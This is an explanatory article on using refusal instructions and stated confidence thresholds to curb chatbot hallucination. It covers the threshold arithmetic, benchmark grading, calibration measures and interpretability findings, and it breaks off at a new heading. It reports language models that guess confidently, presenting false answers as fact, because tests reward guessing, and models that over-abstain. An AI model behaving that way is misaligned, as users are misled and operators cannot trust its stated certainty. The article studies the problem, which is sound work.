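# Confidence thresholds and refusal instructions as a remedy for chatbot hallucination

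## What are confidence thresholds and refusal instructions meant to do?

Many companies and public bodies answer customers' questions with chatbots built on large language models, programs that learn from large collections of text to continue a passage plausibly. A plausible continuation can be false, and researchers call it a hallucination when the model presents it as fact. Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations*, asked ChatGPT, Claude and DeepSeek what the letters PGGB stand for and received three different expansions, all wrong. None of them admitted not knowing or asked for context, as a reliable human assistant would. A company's chatbot might make the same kind of error by inventing a refund period or a fee.

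An inexpensive remedy for hallucination is to ask the chatbot to decline when it is unsure. The operator puts this request in the system prompt, the instructions that precede each conversation and that the customer usually never sees. A refusal instruction permits or tells the model to abstain when unsure, without specifying a level of certainty. A stated confidence threshold specifies one, such as 75%, below which the model should abstain. Either way, the operator gives up some answers, hoping that a large share of them would have been false.

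Abstaining here means declining to answer because the model lacks the answer or is not certain enough of it. *Know Your Limits*, a survey of abstention research by Wen, Yao and colleagues, uses the term more broadly, for any refusal to answer. A model may abstain because the question is unanswerable or ambiguous, because it has too little confidence in its answer, or because the answer may conflict with human values such as safety and privacy. Refusing a harmful request falls under the last of these and has little to do with hallucination, since a chatbot that strictly refuses dangerous requests can still make up a detail such as a cancellation fee.

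### How a customer chatbot is put together

*Customer support agent*, a guide from Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, uses the example of Eva, a chatbot for a fictional car insurer. Eva's instructions begin with a few sentences on who it is and what it can help with. They then give facts about the company (opening hours, products, what each policy covers), five sample exchanges and five rules, including not to speculate about future products and not to make promises without authority. The sample program sends all of this to the model before the customer's first message and does not show it in the chat window. None of the five rules covers what to do when the model is unsure of a fact.

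An insurer with three products can fit its facts into the prompt, but a larger organisation needs retrieval, in which software searches the organisation's documents for passages relevant to the question and adds them to the prompt for the model to answer from. GOV.UK Chat, the British government's chatbot, uses retrieval. According to the Government Digital Service's *GOV.UK Chat privacy notice*, the system sends the user's question and relevant extracts from GOV.UK pages to a model from Anthropic, which writes the answer. The Government Digital Service's *Developing GOV.UK Chat* (2026) adds that the system re-orders the search results to put current and relevant pages first. It also classifies each question and routes it to a suitable kind of response, so the operator can divert a question before the model drafts anything. According to the official transparency record, DSIT's *GOV.UK Chat*,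 the system also asks the model to ignore its earlier training data. This request in the prompt does not remove what the model learned in training, and its effect depends on how well the model follows it.

Operators give the model tools, rather than documents, for facts that change from hour to hour or differ between customers. Eva passes the car's details to a small program that returns the premium, rather than estimating it.

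Some operators also check the draft before the customer sees it. AWS's *Use contextual grounding check to filter hallucinations in responses* describes a tool for this from Amazon's cloud business. The software scores every draft for grounding (whether the source documents support it) and relevance (whether it addresses the question). The operator sets a minimum for each score, anywhere from 0 to 0.99. With both at 0.7, the software can block any draft that scores lower on either and show a prepared message instead. In AWS's banking example, the source gives 23.99% as the charge for late credit card payments, but the draft gives it as the card's transaction charge, so the draft is relevant but ungrounded. This kind of cut-off is an external threshold, because software outside the model applies it. The grounding score measures support in the supplied documents, so 0.7 does not mean a 70% chance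 of being right, and a false answer copied faithfully from an outdated page could still score well.

Passing a conversation from the chatbot to human staff is called escalation. Anthropic suggests that a support chatbot should typically handle 70 to 80% of inquiries without human help and that operators should aim for at least 95% accuracy in recognising which conversations need a person. These two targets conflict whenever an abstention sends the conversation to an employee, whose time costs money.

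Mitigations act at different points in this chain. Training changes the model before any company deploys it, while retrieval and tools change the information the model works from. Refusal instructions and stated thresholds sit in the system prompt and work only to the extent that the model follows them. An external threshold acts on the finished draft whether or not the model follows instructions, but it needs a score that separates good drafts from bad ones. The model, the software or the customer can start an escalation at almost any point.

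### What the instructions look like

Anthropic advises operators to give the model explicit permission to admit uncertainty. In the sample prompt in *Reduce hallucinations*, Anthropic instructs a model analysing a possible company takeover to reply "I don't have enough information to confidently assess this" if it is unsure or the report lacks the necessary information. Anthropic writes that the technique "can drastically reduce false information", but gives no measurement.

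Another sample on the same page, for reviewing a privacy policy, has the model first extract exact quotations and reply "No relevant quotes found" if there are none. This is also a refusal instruction, but its trigger is easier to check because anyone can look in the policy for a matching passage, while the model's uncertainty can't be looked up. An operator whose chatbot answers from company documents can write either kind of instruction, or both.

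Wordings that include a percentage come mostly from research. In *Abstention Is Not Threshold Compliance*, Moon (2026) tried several on openly available models. One tells the model to answer only if "more than 75% sure that your answer is correct" and otherwise to abstain. A longer version appears in *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2025), the preprint that preceded the article by Kalai and colleagues. It begins "Answer only if you are > t confident", where t is the chosen level, and justifies this with a scoring scheme in which a correct answer earns a point, "I don't know" earns nothing, and a mistake loses a number of points that depends on t. The preprint proposes adding this text to the questions in tests of language models, following the example of school and university entrance exams that deduct marks for wrong answers and announce this beforehand. A company that writes "answer only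 if you are 75% sure" into a support chatbot is therefore using wording designed for tests. Kalai and colleagues concede that users rarely specify a confidence threshold in real prompts.

The sample escalation rule in OpenAI's *Realtime prompting guide*, which concerns voice agents, tells the model to hand over to a human when there is a safety risk, when the user asks for a human or is severely dissatisfied, and when the request is out of scope. It should also hand over after two failed tool attempts on the same task, or after three consecutive turns in which it heard nothing or could not match what it heard. The model must then say "Thanks for your patience—I'm connecting you with a specialist now" and call the tool that transfers the conversation. The numerical thresholds in this rule are counts of events, which ordinary software could track just as well, and low confidence in an answer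 is not among the conditions. A chatbot could give a calm customer a fluent but false account of the refund policy without meeting any of these conditions, so this type of escalation rule does not replace a refusal instruction.

### The rule behind a threshold

Why 75%, and not 60% or 95%? The number follows from how bad a wrong answer is compared with no answer. Suppose a correct answer is worth 1 point, an abstention 0, and an error costs L points. If the model has probability p of being right, the expected score from answering is

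p × 1 − (1 − p) × L.

Answering pays when this exceeds the 0 that abstention would earn. Collecting the terms in p gives p(1 + L) > L, and therefore

p > t, where t = L / (1 + L).

If an error does as much damage as a correct answer does good (L = 1), the model should answer whenever it is more than 50% likely to be right. If an error does three times as much damage (L = 3), the threshold rises to 75%, and at L = 9 it is 90%. Conversely, a threshold t implies a penalty of t / (1 − t). (*Why Language Models Hallucinate* mistakenly lists the penalty for 75% as 2, but its own formula gives 3.) At L = 0, the threshold is zero and a guess can never lower the score. Most well-known tests of language models score answers this way, which is one reason models guess.

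Kalai and colleagues prefer to state the same rule as a reward. A correct answer earns 1 point, an error 0, and an abstention t, the confidence threshold. At a threshold of 75%, the model can abstain and receive 0.75 points, or answer and receive either 1 or 0. Subtracting t from every score and dividing by 1 − t gives the version with penalties, so the best decision on every question is the same under both.

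The idea is much older than chatbots. Chow (1970), in *On optimum recognition error and reject tradeoff*, described the optimum rule for rejecting an input in a pattern-recognition system and showed how the error and rejection rates depend on each other. *Optimal strategies for reject option classifiers* expresses Chow's model in terms of losses, so that the system should abstain when the expected loss from a prediction exceeds the loss from rejecting. The chatbot formula is a case of this rule. An abstention scores 1 point less than a correct answer and an error scores 1 + L points less, so abstaining is better when (1 − p)(1 + L) > 1, or p < L / (1 + L).

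L is hard to set because some errors do more harm than others. Kalai and colleagues point out that inventing expansions of an acronym does less harm than inventing a capacity limit for a lift, and that overestimating the capacity on a sign is worse than making a small mistake while helping a student to study. They add that OpenAI's published guidelines for its models rank a correct answer above no answer and no answer above a wrong one, but don't quantify the differences. In a single conversation with a company's chatbot, a wrong closing time may lead to a short wasted trip, while a wrong statement about cancellation rights may cost the customer several hundred pounds. A single percentage in the system prompt sets the same threshold for both. Scoring an abstention as zero is also a simplification. If declining carries a penalty of, say, half a point for an employee's time, the threshold at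 L = 3 drops from 75% to 62.5%.

A refusal instruction also implies a threshold but doesn't state it. "If you are unsure" could mean below 50% or below 95% confidence, and the operator has no direct way to tell what cutoff the model uses.

A chatbot can still give a partial answer when it is not confident enough to give a full one. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* describes the ideal as giving the most useful response in which the model is at least t confident, where t is the threshold. With a threshold of 90%, a chatbot that is 60% sure that refunds take five working days, and 95% sure that they go back to the original card, could leave out the first fact and still give the second.

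### A worked example

A hypothetical chatbot answers all 1,000 questions it receives, 850 correctly and 150 wrongly. After the operator adds a refusal instruction, the chatbot declines 200 of those questions, of which it would have answered 110 correctly and 90 wrongly. These figures illustrate how the measures in this field relate to each other. The last column shows the result if the chatbot had declined 200 questions at random.

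| | No instruction | With the instruction | 200 declined at random |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct answers | 850 | 740 | 680 |
| False answers | 150 | 60 | 120 |
| Coverage (share of questions answered) | 100% | 80% | 80% |
| Accuracy on answered questions | 85% | 92.5% | 85% |
| Score at L = 1 | 700 | 680 | 560 |
| Score at L = 3 | 400 | 560 | 320 |
| Score at L = 9 | −500 | 200 | −400 |

False answers fall by 60%, from 150 to 60, and accuracy on answered questions rises from 85% to 92.5%. A company could truthfully advertise either figure, but neither includes the 110 customers who would have received a correct answer and now receive none. These 110 cases are called over-abstention, and they are the trade-off for fewer false answers.

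Whether the instruction improves the score depends on L. It prevents 90 errors, which adds 90 × L points, but it also removes 110 correct answers, which subtracts 110 points. The two effects balance at L = 110/90, or about 1.22. Below that, the company does better without the instruction. At L = 1, for example, the instruction lowers the score from 700 to 680, while at L = 3 it raises the score from 400 to 560. At L = 9 the original chatbot scores −500, which is worse than the 0 scored by a chatbot that declines every question, and the more cautious version scores higher than both.

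The threshold formula gives the same result. The chatbot would have answered 110 of the 200 declined questions correctly, or 55%. As a group, the questions are above the 50% threshold for L = 1, so the chatbot should have answered them, but below the 75% threshold for L = 3, where it was right to decline. The break-even penalty of 1.22 corresponds to a threshold of 55%.

The random column shows how much the result depends on which questions the chatbot declines. Coverage is 80% in both cases, but declining at random leaves accuracy at 85% and lowers the score at L = 1 and L = 3. At L = 9, even declining at random raises the score, because the average answer scores below zero. The instruction did better because 45% of the answers it held back were false, compared with 15% of all answers. This is possible only if something in the model distinguishes unreliable answers from reliable ones.

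### What a stated threshold requires of the model

Writing "75%" into a prompt does not install the rule just derived. Moon breaks compliance down into requirements that can fail separately.

Abstention has to be an available reply. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* opens with a prompt that asks for the birthday of Adam Kalai, who co-wrote the later article, with the words "If you know, just respond with DD-MM". On three attempts, a leading open model gave three different dates, all wrong. The prompt specifies a format for the answer but no wording for declining. The example cannot show whether that omission caused the guesses, but an operator can easily remove the doubt by supplying the wording. Moon's most explicit version is "Reply with only your answer, or with 'I abstain'". A line like this can raise abstention by itself, even without a percentage. If a company adds a threshold and an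 "I don't know" option in the same edit and the chatbot then declines more often, the company cannot tell which change caused the increase.

The model also needs a usable estimate of its chance of being right. If the chatbot in the example reported 95% certainty for every answer, all 1,000 answers would clear the 75% threshold and all 150 errors would reach customers. A useful estimate has to be calibrated, so that answers given 80% certainty are right about 80% of the time, and it has to discriminate, giving right answers higher values than wrong ones. Chow's rule assumes accurate probabilities. *Multiple Reject Thresholds* shows that the rule no longer gives the best trade-off between errors and rejections when the probabilities are inaccurate. It proposes a separate threshold for each class of input, with tests on remote-sensing images. An operator might similarly set different thresholds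 for billing and delivery questions, though this would be awkward to do in a single sentence of a prompt.

Finally, the model has to compare its estimate with the number in the prompt and act on the result. Nobody can observe this comparison directly, but Moon derives two consequences that an outsider can test by asking the same questions under different thresholds. Coverage must not rise as the threshold rises, and a question that the model declines at 50% must not receive an answer at 90%. Both checks assume that the stated number does not itself alter the model's estimate of being right. A chatbot can also pass both checks while ignoring the threshold, for example by declining the same 200 questions at 50%, 75% and 90%.

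## Why do language models guess instead of saying they do not know?

Telling a chatbot to decline when unsure works against a tendency to guess that it acquired in training. Kalai and colleagues, three of whom have worked at OpenAI, explain this tendency in two steps. A model first learns to predict the next word in a very large amount of text, which makes errors likely on facts that follow no pattern. Later training could teach the model to decline questions about such facts, but developers compare models on tests that give no credit for declining.

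### Errors on facts without a pattern

False statements in the training text can cause false answers, but the first step of the argument shows that a model would still make errors if the text had none. A model can learn spelling and grammar from examples because they follow patterns that recur throughout the text. Birthdays follow no such pattern, so knowing other people's birthdays does not help a model with one that the text never mentioned.

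To make this precise, Kalai and colleagues compare producing a valid response with the task of recognising one. For the recognition task, they mix valid responses from the training text with an equal share of randomly chosen errors, and the judge has to label each one as valid or not. Any language model can serve as the judge, because it assigns a probability to every possible response. It accepts a response if that probability exceeds 1/|E|, where |E| is the number of possible errors. The theorem connects the two tasks:

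error rate in producing ≥ 2 × error rate in recognising − |V|/|E| − δ.

Here |V| is the number of valid responses, and δ is the gap between the total probability the model gives the accepted responses and their total probability in the training text.

The factor of 2 comes from how the recognition task weights errors. Each possible error makes up 1/(2|E|) of the task, but the judge accepts it only if the model would produce it with a probability above 1/|E|, which is at least twice that share. The judge can also wrongly reject valid responses. If δ is small, the model has to give responses below the cut-off about as much total probability as the training text does. When few of those responses are valid, most of that probability goes to errors.

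A model with no information about someone's birthday might spread its guesses evenly over 365 dates. When used to judge whether a given date is valid, it rejects every date, so it gets the valid half of the task wrong and has an error rate of 50%. By the theorem, its error rate when producing birthdays is then close to 100%, which is consistent with each guess having a 1 in 365 chance of being right.

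Kalai and colleagues estimate how common such facts are with a method from Alan Turing, who estimated the chance of meeting something new from the share of a sample that appeared exactly once. If 20% of the birthday facts in the training text appear once, about 20% of further birthday questions will probably be about people whose birthdays the text never gave. A model that has just finished this stage of training should therefore hallucinate on at least about 20% of birthday facts. Capital cities appear many times, so the method sets no minimum error rate for them, and models rarely get them wrong.

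The "about" matters. With s for the share of facts that appear once and N for the number of training examples, the full bound is

error rate ≥ s − 2/|E| − (35 + 6 ln N)/√N − δ,

and it holds with a probability of at least 99%. For birthdays, with 100 million examples and δ at zero, 20% becomes 18%. With one million examples, the third term alone takes off almost 12 percentage points. The bound is nearly the best possible for large N, since Kalai and colleagues also prove that some method can keep δ at zero and err only about as often as s.

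A model that answers every question with "I don't know" never hallucinates. This is consistent with the theorem because such a model differs greatly from its training text, which mostly does give answers, so its δ is large and the bound no longer restricts it. Next-word training tends to push δ toward zero, because whenever δ is not zero, the model could improve its predictions by scaling some of its probabilities up or down. Kalai and Vempala called an earlier version of the result *Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate*, where "calibrated" refers to this match with the training text, not to how well a model's confidence fits its success rate. When OpenAI announced *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, it nevertheless denied that hallucinations are inevitable, because a model can abstain. Both claims can be true because later training can break the match.

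The evidence for this first step is reasonably good. Kalai and colleagues cite follow-up experiments by Miao and Kearns (2026) that largely corroborate the relationship between hallucination, facts that appear once, and calibration. Invented references, a well-known failing of language models, are harder to explain this way, because authors publicise their papers and books, so most references should appear in the training text several times. Kalai and colleagues suggest that a neural network may store titles less reliably than a database would. This would be a separate cause of error, and a company therefore cannot assume that its chatbot will get a fact right just because the fact appears widely on the web.

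### Tests that reward a guess

The second step concerns what happens after next-word training, when developers refine a model and choose which version to release. Most tests give 1 point for a correct answer and 0 for anything else, including "I don't know", so guessing is the best strategy. Because there are finitely many possible answers and at least one is correct, at least one must have a probability p above zero of being correct. Giving that answer earns p points on average, while abstaining earns nothing. Guessing an unknown birthday, for example, earns an average of 1/365 of a point.

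To check how common this kind of grading is, Kalai and colleagues looked at ten tests taken from four leaderboards in June 2025: MMLU-Pro, GPQA, Omni-MATH, IFEval, WildBench, BIG-Bench Hard, the hardest part of MATH, MuSR, SWE-bench and Humanity's Last Exam. Nine give essentially no credit for admitting uncertainty. In the exception, WildBench, a language model rates replies to real users' requests on a ten-point scale. Even there, "I don't know" could earn 3 or 4 because it doesn't help the user, while a fair reply containing hallucinations could earn 5 or 6.

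Humanity's Last Exam, a set of 2,500 expert-level questions, reports how well a model's stated confidence matches its results. Kalai and colleagues argue that this is not enough to discourage bluffing, because a model could give only false answers, attach 0% confidence to each, and still achieve a perfect calibration score.

A comparison of two small OpenAI models on SimpleQA, a test of 4,326 short factual questions, shows the effect of the grading. Kalai and colleagues asked the questions once without further instruction and once with a note telling the model to make its best guess, because only correct answers earn credit.

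| | Correct | Wrong | No answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5-mini, no instruction | 16.0% | 20.8% | 63.2% |
| o4-mini, no instruction | 20.6% | 76.8% | 2.6% |
| GPT-5-mini, told to guess | 21.8% | 76.7% | 1.5% |
| o4-mini, told to guess | 20.2% | 79.3% | 0.4% |

In the ordinary setting, a leaderboard that counts correct answers would rank o4-mini 4.6 points above GPT-5-mini, although o4-mini gave more than three and a half times as many wrong answers. Of the questions each model answered, GPT-5-mini got 43% right and o4-mini got 21% right. OpenAI's announcement shows the same pattern in an earlier evaluation, where GPT-5-mini got 22% of questions right and 26% wrong, while o4-mini got 24% right and 75% wrong.

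The third row of the table suggests that most of the answers GPT-5-mini had withheld would have been wrong. Adding one sentence that told it to guess removed almost all of its caution. It attempted another 61.7% of the questions but gained only 5.8 points of correct answers, so about one in eleven of the extra answers was right. Its caution had therefore lost it few correct answers. Under the threshold formula, the extra guesses would be worth making only if the penalty for a wrong answer were less than about a tenth of the credit for a correct one. Few companies would set the penalty that low for a question about refunds.

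### How often current models guess

SimpleQA dates from 2024, and the two models in the table are now old. The testing company Artificial Analysis tests newer models with AA-Omniscience. The paper *AA-Omniscience* (Jackson, Keating and colleagues, 2025) introduced the test with 6,000 questions on 42 topics, including law, health and software engineering. The current version has 3,000 questions. According to the company's published methodology, models answer without tools such as web search, and another model grades each reply as correct, incorrect, partial or not attempted.

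The test has an unusual definition of a hallucination rate. Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1* defines it as

incorrect / (incorrect + partial + not attempted).

The hallucination rate covers only the questions a model did not answer correctly, and is the share of those to which it gave a wrong answer rather than a partial one or none. The chatbot from the worked example, with 850 correct and 150 false answers, would have a hallucination rate of 100%, although only 15% of its answers were false. With the refusal instruction, its rate would be 60/260, or 23%.

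On the current version, two Google models, Gemini 4 Carbon and Gemini 4 Argon, have the lowest rates, at 4%. LFM3-1.7B, a far smaller model, is third at 8%. This fits a remark in OpenAI's announcement that a small model may recognise its limits more easily. In its example, a model that has learned no Māori can decline every question in Māori, while one that has learned some must estimate how likely each answer is to be right. A low rate does not mean a model is knowledgeable, since a model that declined every question would score 0%.

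Claude Fable 5.2, from Anthropic, has the highest accuracy, 79%, and the highest net score, 67. The net score subtracts wrong answers from correct ones, so the model must have answered about 12% of the questions wrongly. This implies a hallucination rate of roughly 57% (between 51% and 63%, given the rounding). The model still guesses wrongly on more than half of the questions it doesn't get right, but it misses fewer questions than any other model. When Artificial Analysis (2025) launched the test, frontier models had net scores only slightly above zero, on a question set that was easier for most models than the current one.

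Results from September 2026 on the older question set were mixed. Artificial Analysis (2026) measured a hallucination rate of 92% for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol and 51% for its successor, GPT-6 Astra, while accuracy rose by 4 points. In the same month, Artificial Analysis found that Claude Fable 5.1 guessed more than Claude Fable 5. Its hallucination rate rose from 63.6% to 72.6%, and its accuracy from 65.4% to 67.2%. Per 100 questions, that is about two more correct answers and two more wrong ones, so the net score did not change. If a wrong answer lost three times as many points as a correct one earned, the newer model would have scored lower. The Decoder's *Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 costs well below Fable 5* reported that Claude Opus 5's hallucination rate also rose, by 14 points to 50%, because the model answers more often when uncertain.

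These rates come from models answering from memory, on questions that Artificial Analysis chose for their difficulty. A support chatbot that is given the right policy page will face far fewer such questions.

### Do the tests cause the guessing?

The proof that guessing raises scores does not show that models guess because of the scores. OpenAI concedes in its announcement that evaluations "do not directly cause hallucinations". The proposed explanation is that scores influence models indirectly. Developers keep the data, methods and versions that do well on prominent tests, and over many such choices models gradually become more likely to guess. Kalai and colleagues illustrate this with a simple consistency check, which reduced errors in four frontier models but also lowered their accuracy, so a developer who looks only at accuracy would reject it. The experiment has no data on whether developers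 actually reject such methods for this reason.

Kalai and colleagues offer a proof about incentives and describe behaviour that is consistent with it. They did not run a direct test, which would involve training two copies of the same model, penalising errors in the grading of only one, and counting how often each abstains.

If the people who rate a model's replies during training prefer a definite answer to "I don't know", the model will learn to guess even without leaderboards. A developer may also decide that its customers want an attempt at every question. The rise in guessing from Claude Fable 5 to 5.1 is consistent with any of these explanations.

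The differences between models are harder to reconcile with a strong version of the account. GPT-5-mini and o4-mini had the same developer and the same public tests, yet one declined 63% of the SimpleQA questions and the other 3%. Gemini 4 Carbon's rate of 4% likewise shows that a developer can train a model to abstain while most leaderboards still reward guessing. The tests probably encourage guessing, but weakly enough that a determined developer can resist.

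The survey is also somewhat out of date. Anthropic's report on Claude Opus 4.6 used a net score that subtracts a point for each error, and Artificial Analysis now includes abstention in its main index of model intelligence. Accuracy on AA-Omniscience makes up 10% of that index, and 1 minus the hallucination rate makes up another 5%, so a model that always guesses gets none of that 5%.

This scoring has its own flaw, because the index can penalise a very accurate model for a correct answer. This is the opposite of the problem that Kalai and colleagues set out to fix. Suppose a model answers 79 of 100 questions correctly and 12 wrongly, and declines 9. Its hallucination rate is 12/21, or 57%. If it now answers one of the nine declined questions correctly, the rate rises to 12/20, or 60%, though it has made no new error. Its contribution to the index falls slightly, from 10.04 points to 10.00.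 The net score avoids this flaw, but it sets the penalty for an error at 1, which fixes the threshold at 50%.

Kalai and colleagues propose stating the penalty in each question, which would remove that restriction. They acknowledge, though, that a test without a stated penalty could measure whether a model can judge for itself how serious a mistake would be. A customer chatbot has to make that judgment whenever its instructions don't cover it.

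### What happens inside the model

Incentives explain why a developer might end up with a model that guesses, but not what happens inside the model when it guesses, including whether it has any internal sign that it doesn't know the answer.

Anthropic's *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (2025) traced part of this process in Claude 3.5 Haiku. The researchers studied features, which are patterns of internal activity that correspond to recognisable concepts. One group of features leads the model to reply that it can't answer, and these are active by default. When a question names someone familiar, such as the basketball player Michael Jordan, features for known entities suppress them and the model answers. When a question named an unfamiliar person, Michael Batkin, they stayed active. When the researchers artificially activated the features for known answers, the model claimed that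 Batkin plays chess. Hallucinations could arise naturally in the same way if a name is familiar enough to switch off the default but the model has not learned the fact in question.

In *The Commit-Abstain Circuit*, Nguyen, Xu and colleagues (2026) studied ten open models with 3 to 14 billion parameters, using questions that have no known answer or whose answer is missing from the supplied text. Just before a model writes its first word, it scores every word that could come next. The researchers compared the highest score among words that begin an abstention with the highest score among all other words. The difference predicted whether the model would answer or abstain in 97.6% of cases.

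This difference also helps predict whether a question can be answered. When one answerable and one unanswerable question were picked at random, the models leaned more towards answering the answerable one about 81% of the time, compared with 50% by chance. Yet they still leaned towards answering 27% of the unanswerable questions, ranging from 11% for the best model to 41% for the worst.

Nguyen and colleagues looked for the parts responsible by attaching an adjustable gate to each component of a model and training the gates to separate the two kinds of question. They then pushed all the gates towards open, and separately towards closed, and noted which ones resisted. In a typical model, the gates on about 5% of the components resisted. Components that promote answering tend to act in earlier layers, while those that promote abstaining act late and are often too weak to reverse the tendency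 to answer that has already built up.

Strengthening the late components reduced the share of unanswerable questions the models answered from 29.6% to 19.7%, but it raised false abstentions from 32.0% to 41.5%, the same trade-off as in the worked example. A small classifier that read the same components raised the share of correct decisions to answer or abstain by 12 points, to 81%, and cut false abstentions to 12.7%. The components evidently contained more information about answerability than the models used.

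The two studies disagree about the order of events. In Claude 3.5 Haiku, abstention comes first and recognition overrides it, whereas in the open models the lean towards answering comes first and abstention is a late correction. The studies used different models, methods and questions, so both descriptions may be right. Either way, a model can have an internal signal that it lacks the answer and still answer, and a refusal instruction could use that signal. Nguyen and colleagues did not examine wrong answers to questions that do have an answer, such as a misremembered cancellation fee, and a model may have no such signal for those.

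## How well can a model judge whether its answer is right?

When a question has a right answer, such as the amount of a cancellation fee, an abstention rule needs some indication of whether the model's answer is correct. Researchers mainly use four measures of the model's confidence. Operators can get two of them from any commercial model, but the other two only from some.

### Four measures of confidence

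A language model writes in tokens, which are words or parts of words, and before each one it gives every possible token a probability. On a multiple-choice question, these probabilities measure confidence directly. Kadavath, Conerly and colleagues (2022), in *Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know*, labelled the options with letters, ended the prompt just before the answer and read off the probability of each letter. Confidence is harder to measure on open questions, because "Paris" and "It's Paris" are the same answer but split the probability between them. A high probability can also reflect only fluent wording. Xiong, Hu and colleagues (2023), in *Can LLMs Express Their Uncertainty?*, give the example "Chocolate milk comes from brown cows", where every word fits naturally but the sentence is false.

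The simplest measure is stated confidence. The software prompts the model for a number from 0 to 100 or a phrase such as "almost certain", either with the answer or straight after it.

Kadavath and colleagues introduced a measure called P(True). The model first answers the question. In a new prompt, it is then shown the question and the proposed answer, and asked whether the answer is (A) true or (B) false. P(True) is the probability the model gives (A). Because only two replies are possible, different wordings of the answer no longer matter. Kadavath and colleagues also trained models to estimate, before answering, the chance that they know the answer. This estimate is called P(IK), for "I know".

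The last measure is agreement among repeated samples. A model's replies usually vary a little from one attempt to the next, so the software can ask the same question M times and count the number m that match the original answer:

confidence = m / M.

If seven out of ten replies to the same question give the fee as £40, the confidence in £40 is 70%. A second model usually has to judge which replies mean the same thing.

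Stated confidence and agreement need only text, so every commercial interface provides them, though measuring agreement across ten samples costs roughly ten times as much as generating one. Token probabilities and an exact P(True) require the provider to release the probabilities. *ConfidenceBench* (ffrench-Constant, Huang and colleagues, 2026) reports that providers of commercial models often restrict this access. Access varies by model, however, and *Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior* (Kumaran, Daw and colleagues, 2026) used token probabilities for GPT-4o obtained through OpenAI's ordinary interface. Without token probabilities, an operator can approximate P(True) by asking the true-or-false question repeatedly and counting the "true" replies, as *Just Ask for Calibration* (Tian, Mitchell and colleagues, 2023) did. An operator that runs an open model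 on its own computers can use all four measures.

### Calibration error and AUROC

The usual measure of calibration is the expected calibration error. The software sorts answers into bins by confidence, usually ten, and compares the average confidence in each bin with the share of its answers that are right:

ECE = Σ (n_b / N) × |accuracy_b − confidence_b|,

where n_b is the number of answers in bin b and N is the total. Zero is perfect.

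AUROC (the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve) measures discrimination. It is the probability that a randomly chosen right answer has a higher confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one, counting ties as half. A score of 0.5 is no better than chance, and 1 is a perfect ranking. The Brier score reflects both discrimination and calibration. It is the average squared difference between the confidence and the outcome, which is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, so lower is better.

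Suppose three chatbots each draft answers to 1,000 questions and get 700 right. Chatbot A reports 70% confidence in every answer. Chatbot B reports 99% confidence in each right answer and 95% in each wrong one. Chatbot C reports 90% confidence in 600 answers, of which 540 are right, and 40% in the other 400, of which 160 are right.

| | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Expected calibration error | 0 | 0.28 | 0 |
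| AUROC | 0.50 | 1.00 | 0.79 |
| Brier score | 0.21 | 0.27 | 0.15 |
| Answers above a 75% threshold | 0 | 1,000 (300 false) | 600 (60 false) |
| Answers above a 97% threshold | 0 | 700 (none false) | 0 |

A is perfectly calibrated, yet no threshold can separate its wrong answers from its right ones. Any cut-off below 70% lets all 300 errors through, and any cut-off above 70% also blocks the 700 right answers. B is badly calibrated, but a cut-off of 97% removes every error. The operator would have to check a sample of B's answers to find that cut-off, and a 75% threshold in the system prompt would block none of B's answers. A stated threshold of 75% works as intended only for C, and even then it lets through 60 false answers and withholds 160 correct ones.

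A low calibration error is therefore weak evidence that a threshold will work. *On the Pitfalls of Verbalized Confidence Priors for Calibrating Large Reasoning Models* (2026) warns of the problem seen in chatbot A and recommends reporting AUROC alongside calibration error.

### How assistant training distorts token probabilities

Before developers turn a language model into an assistant, its token probabilities are often well calibrated. Kadavath and colleagues found this in 2022 on a wide range of multiple-choice questions, and calibration improved as models grew to 52 billion parameters. The models did less well at judging their own answers. Without worked examples in the prompt, the probability they gave that an answer was true, called P(True), stayed close to 50% whether the answer was right or wrong. Adding 20 examples made P(True) reasonably well calibrated, and showing a model several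 of its own attempts helped it judge one of them.

In *Trained on Tokens, Calibrated on Concepts*, Nakkiran, Bradley and colleagues (2025) explain the good calibration much as Kalai and colleagues explain the match between a model and its training text. They argue that next-word training tends to correct any mismatch that a simple rescaling of probabilities would fix, including too much probability on the model's top answer. They have proved only part of this argument, but it fits their measurements. They tested models on four sets of open questions, measuring confidence by the agreement among 50 sampled answers. Nearly all models trained only to predict the next word were well calibrated, including some with fewer than a billion parameters, except when they reasoned step by step. The theory doesn't predict good calibration in that case, because a model can't predict its final answer before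 working it out.

Assistant training usually starts with supervised tuning, in which the model imitates sample replies. Preference tuning then moves the model towards replies that people, or another model, prefer. It rewards the preferred answer, and nothing in that reward keeps 30% of the probability on alternatives that are right 30% of the time. Kadavath and colleagues found that their preference-tuned models looked very badly calibrated. Tian and colleagues raise the same concern, citing OpenAI's 2023 report on GPT-4.

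Moon measured how overconfidence changed during training in four families of open models with 3 to 8 billion parameters, whose developers had released the intermediate versions. On multiple-choice questions, the average probability of the chosen option exceeded accuracy by about 0.16 after supervised tuning and 0.25 after preference tuning. This gap grew by 0.093, mostly because the probabilities rose, as accuracy fell by only half a percentage point.

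Temperature scaling removed most of this effect. The method divides the scores behind the token probabilities by a single number, the temperature, fitted on questions with known answers. A temperature of 2.5 largely corrected the models of Kadavath and colleagues. When a model chooses between two options, that temperature lowers a probability of 99% to 86% and one of 95% to 76%, without changing their order. In Moon's models, once each version had its own fitted temperature, the calibration error differed by no more than 0.015 between the two stages and AUROC by no more than 0.016. Preference tuning had mostly exaggerated the probabilities and left the ranking of right and wrong answers intact.

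It is probably not the only cause, since Moon's models were already overconfident by 0.16 before it began. *Large Language Models Are Overconfident in Their Own Responses* (Sanz-Guerrero, Mager and von der Wense, 2026) compared six open models before and after all their assistant training. On average, accuracy rose by 3.7 percentage points, but calibration error rose by 13 points, and by almost 3 more when the prompt used a chat format. The increase in calibration error varied widely between models. It rose from 0.06 to 0.11 in the larger of two Llama models and from 0.06 to 0.42 in the smaller of two Gemma models.

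The probabilities a commercial model assigns to its answers can closely match how often those answers are right. *Capabilities of GPT-4 on Medical Challenge Problems* (2023) reports that when GPT-4 assigned an average probability of 0.96 to its answers on medical exam questions, 93% of them were right. At a similar probability, its predecessor, GPT-3.5, was right 55% of the time.

### Why stated confidence runs high

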